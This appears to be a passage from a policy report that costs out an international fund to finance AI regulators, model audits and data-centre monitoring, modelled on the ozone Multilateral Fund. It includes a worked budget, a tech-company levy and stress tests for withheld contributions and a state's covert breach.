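If a government can comply but won't, the fund should penalize it without harming its regulator. The fund could suspend the country's vote on its board, or stop paying for a computing cluster that a minister had promised to voters. Cutting aid would matter little to a rich state, so the agreement would need the trade or access penalties that apply to states outside it.

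### Why AI needs faster decisions

The ozone fund's schedule would be too slow for AI. Under its agreement with China, if the country had breached its national limit in January 2013, payments would normally not have been affected until the last meeting of the fund's committee in 2014, almost two years later. At the 2025 rate, American developers would release about 113 notable AI models in 23 months. The committee meets two or three times a year, and missing a deadline by a week can delay a tranche until the next meeting.

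Delays can start before a fund has approved any project. The Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in developing countries, pays through organisations it has accredited. The fund first checks how they manage money and whether they can prevent environmental and social harm. These checks have often taken two years or more, and national bodies with few staff have found them especially hard. After accreditation, organisations have had to negotiate a legal agreement and get each project approved. In 2025 the fund's board adopted a simpler procedure.

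An AI fund could accept organisations that another international fund has already checked, and give new ones a small grant while it examines them. Suppose it advances $200,000 to each of ten new incident-response offices, and one wastes all of it. The average loss is $20,000 per office, which is probably better than leaving all ten countries for 18 months with no one to answer a warning. The same reasoning would not justify advancing $20 million for a data centre.

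Reviews could also be more frequent without becoming superficial. A thorough evaluation of one model can take four months, so a fund can't demand one every quarter. Each quarter, it can instead check automatic records from data centres, test whether someone answers the incident line, and confirm that a regulator still has its staff. Small quarterly payments could depend on these checks, with a larger yearly payment after a full inspection.

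The board would approve the yearly plan and leave routine payments to the fund's staff. A small panel, with members from both groups, could meet within days to release emergency money or pause a grant. The panel would sometimes make mistakes because its evidence was incomplete, so the full board should review every emergency decision at its next meeting. If the panel wrongly paused a grant, the fund should pay the withheld money at once and cover the cost of the delay.

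## A worked budget for a hypothetical agreement

Suppose that 60 states agree to audit the most capable AI models, monitor large data centres and report serious incidents. Five of them host leading developers and pay their own costs. Another 15 host a total of 200 large data centres, and the remaining 40 host neither. A compliance fund supports the 55 states without leading developers and pays for the audits. Many of the prices below are also invented.

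| Item | Calculation | Yearly cost | Basis for the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators in the 15 host states | 15 × $3 million | $45.0 million | Assumed |
| Regulators in the other 40 | 40 × $500,000 | $20.0 million | Assumed |
| Thorough evaluations of the ten most capable models | 10 × $600,000 | $6.0 million | Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, with assumed salaries |
| Basic audits of 50 other models | 50 × $200,000 | $10.0 million | Curl |
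| Back-checks of 24 of these 60 | A quarter of the original price | $1.6 million | Assumed |
| Accuracy bonuses for evaluators | 60 × $25,000 | $1.5 million | The honesty formula in the section on audits |
| Half the price of monitoring equipment | 50 data centres a year × $500,000, for four years | $25.0 million | Assumed |
| Independent checks of the 55 regulators | 55 × $32,700 | $1.8 million | TEAP |
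| Fees for the agencies that manage grants | 9.6% of $90 million | $8.6 million | TEAP |
| Secretariat, board and treasurer | Same as the ozone fund | $8.8 million | TEAP |
| Total | | $128.3 million | |

The total is a little over half of what the ozone fund will have each year in 2027–2029. Just over half of the total goes to regulators.

### Where the prices come from

Each host state has about 13 data centres. At six weeks of work per visit, as assumed earlier, the regulator needs four inspectors to visit each centre twice a year. It also employs four analysts, and the eight staff together cost $2.4 million a year. The other $600,000 pays for software and legal advice.

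The 200 data centres would need 400 visits a year. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency carried out about 2,900 inspections a year around 2020, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Baker roughly estimates that inspecting AI chips would cost less than nuclear inspections or a similar amount, where "similar" means less than ten times as much. This estimate depends on secure inspection methods that still need development.

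Inspectors also don't have to examine many chips. If a share s of the chips has been tampered with, a random sample of n chips includes at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. Suppose the 200 data centres hold two million chips and operators have tampered with 10,000, or 0.5%. A sample of 460 chips, little more than one per visit, then has a 90% chance of including at least one that was tampered with. If operators had tampered with only 1,000, inspectors would have to examine about 4,600 chips for the same chance.

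For the 40 states without large data centres, $500,000 is generous compared with funding for national ozone offices. TEAP's estimate for those offices in 2027–2029 works out at about $104,000 per country per year. But the small state in the section on regulators needed $300,000 a year, which did not cover its own equipment or replacing staff who leave.

The $200,000 audit price comes from Curl, who based it on a US Chamber of Commerce estimate that AI audits can cost companies "hundreds of thousands of dollars". At that price, the 50 less capable models get only a check of documents and procedures, which saves $20 million a year compared with evaluating all 60 models thoroughly.

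Back-checks save the fund more than they cost in this budget. With the gains and penalties assumed in the section on audits, if the fund back-checked only 12 audits, it would need to pay bonuses of $650,000 per audit, or $39 million in total. Back-checking 24 would cost about $800,000 more but cut total bonuses to $1.5 million. If honest evaluators failed a fifth of their back-checks, however, 24 would no longer be enough to keep bonuses this low, and the fund would do better to back-check 34 and pay no bonuses.

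Nobody has published a reliable price for the monitoring equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says only that devices to measure chips' power use or communication "could be somewhat expensive". The devices probably need no fundamentally new technology, but mass production could take months or years, so the fund might spend little on equipment in its first year. The closest treaty-funded comparison is atmospheric monitoring. In July 2026, the Multilateral Fund set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects, or about $3.1 million each, and another $1.8 million to keep three existing stations running. The AI budget leaves running costs to the data-centre operators.

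Administrative costs are easier to estimate because the ozone fund publishes its own. TEAP lists agency fees of 6.5–9% for the World Bank and two UN agencies, and 11–13% for UNEP and national aid agencies. The ozone fund's secretariat, committee and treasurer cost another $26.4 million over three years. On the same terms, the AI fund would spend $17.4 million a year on administration, or about 16% of its other costs. The ozone fund also pays about $6 million a year towards permanent staff at three agencies. A smaller fund could avoid this expense by using only one agency.

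### A levy on four companies

A levy of 0.02% on the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta would cover the whole budget. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that, at the end of October 2026, the four companies planned to spend $720–740 billion that year.

| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 | Levy at 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $44 million |
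| Google | $195–205 billion | $39–41 million |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $34 million |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $27–29 million |
| Total | $720–740 billion | $144–148 million |

At the midpoint, the levy raises $146 million and leaves $17.7 million a year for a reserve. Each company would pay less than it spends on capital investment in two hours. The companies could still object that they are short of money, since all but Microsoft spent more cash than they generated in the third quarter, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*.

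Capital spending is an imperfect basis for the levy. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, while AI developers that rent their computing power would pay nothing directly. The calculation also omits SpaceX, whose planned investment of $88.1 billion in 2026, reported by Finance.ua, would add almost $18 million. Planned spending can also change quickly. In January the four companies planned to spend about $640 billion, from which the levy would have raised $128 million, leaving no surplus. For 2027, Bank of America expects the largest data-centre companies to spend as much as $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. The same levy would then raise up to $233 million. It would be safer to fix the sum the fund needs and adjust the rate each year.

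The United States could block the levy, because all four companies are American and Congress would have to pass a law to impose it. Members of Congress would probably ask why Chinese companies paid nothing. If the levy were voluntary, any of the four could refuse, and losing Amazon would cut the fund's income by 30%.

The fund would be less exposed if all five states that host leading developers contributed. In this example, the United States is one of them and provides 40%, or $58 million, by charging the four companies 0.008%. The other four states would pay about $22 million each, roughly a quarter of what Lee and Hedlin say Britain spends on its AI Security Institute each year. The stress tests below use this arrangement.

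### The largest contributor withholds its money

If the United States paid nothing, income would fall from $146 million to about $88 million, and the fund would be $40.7 million short. Without a reserve, it could close the gap by making three cuts.

| Cut | Saving, including fees |
|---|---|
| Install no new monitoring equipment | $27.4 million |
| Audit 25 of the less capable models instead of 50 | $6.1 million |
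| Reduce the budget for software and legal advice by $440,000 in each host state | $7.2 million |
| Total | $40.7 million |

These cuts protect every regulator's salaries, the grants to the 40 smaller states, the ten thorough evaluations and the secretariat. The fund would also keep back-checking 40% of the remaining audits. Equipment is cut first because delaying it does less lasting damage than dismissing inspectors, though each year without the money would leave 50 data centres waiting for equipment.

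Postponing work defers its cost without reducing it. TEAP gave the ozone fund two timetables for cutting HFCs, and the one with lower costs in 2027–2029 moves at least $268 million into the following six years.

A reserve would make the first year much easier. After two normal years the fund would have saved about $35 million, and cutting 25 basic audits would cover the rest of the gap. If the agreement also capped each contribution at 22%, as the ozone fund does, a refusal by the largest contributor would leave a gap of only $14.4 million. The fund could close that gap without using the reserve by postponing about half of that year's equipment.

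### Costs double

If every cost except the secretariat's doubled, the fund would need $248 million a year, and contributors would have to pay 70% more. They could easily afford it. Even if the four companies paid the whole bill, a levy of 0.034% would cover it, which is about three hours of their capital spending.

Governments might refuse to raise the sum anyway. With $146 million, the fund could pay for the host states' regulators, the ten thorough evaluations and the checks on regulators, but it would have to drop the monitoring equipment and the 50 basic audits. The 40 smaller states would still get $500,000 each, though that would buy half as much as before. Even after these cuts, the fund would be almost $1 million short.

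Doubling one cost at a time shows which prices matter most.

| What doubles | Extra cost per year, including fees |
|---|---|
| Regulators in host states | $49 million |
| Monitoring equipment | $27 million |
| Regulators in other states | $22 million |
| Audits and evaluations | $16 million |
| Secretariat, board and treasurer | $9 million |
| Back-checks, bonuses and checks of regulators | $5 million |

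Host regulators are the largest cost, but a fairly predictable one because most of the money goes to salaries. The cost of monitoring equipment is much less certain. In the earlier example, equipment for a data centre with 10,000 chips had an incremental cost of $3 million, or $300 per chip. The $1 million assumed here would have to buy something simpler, such as meters for groups of chips. If each data centre needed the $3 million version, the fund's total budget would rise to about $183 million. At $300 per chip, equipment for data centres with 100,000 chips would cost the fund $750 million a year, almost six times the total budgeted here.

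The fund can protect itself by paying a fixed $500,000 per data centre whatever the equipment costs, with a larger sum for universities and other small operators.

Even so, the budget depends more on American participation than on any of these prices. Doubling nearly every price adds about $120 million a year. An American refusal to participate would cost the fund all $146 million if the levy on the four companies were its only income.

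### A funded state breaks the rules

Suppose a host state's government has secretly helped an operator run unmonitored chips, and inspectors find out two years into a four-year grant. The state was due $12 million for its regulator and about $6.7 million for equipment. The fund has paid half of that, or about $9.3 million. It stops all further payments except $300,000 a year for incident reporting, so it withholds about $8.7 million. It leaves the installed equipment in place because inspectors still need the records.

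How much the fund can still withhold depends on the payment schedule. Two ozone projects are paying chemical plants in Argentina and Mexico to destroy HFC-23 from 2021 to 2030. According to TEAP's figures, Argentina was due to have received 77% of its money by the end of 2025, the halfway point, and Mexico only 48%. Most of Argentina's grant was for equipment at the start, while most of Mexico's covers running costs and depends on how much gas inspectors confirm the plant has destroyed. An AI regulator's grant should look more like Mexico's, with regular payments for salaries and little money in advance.

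The fund should set the withheld money aside in case the state returns to compliance. TEAP similarly included $10.2 million in its estimate for 2027–2029 in case three countries whose HCFC phase-out plans had been cancelled submitted new ones.

The breach has little financial effect on the fund, which spends about 3% less each year. The state loses only $8.7 million. In an earlier example, a developer valued one forbidden training run at $500 million. The loss would not deter a government that hoped for even a small part of that, so deterrence would depend on trade and access penalties.

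Catching the breach may be the hardest part. If the 10,000 altered chips in the earlier example were all in this state's declared data centres, a random sample of 30 would probably include one, but no amount of sampling there would find chips in a secret building. Baker recounts that nuclear inspectors repeatedly missed secret facilities while their system concentrated on declared ones. They now rely partly on tips from national intelligence agencies. The budget has no money for finding hidden data centres, so the first few million dollars of the yearly surplus might be best spent on tracking chip sales and following up tips.
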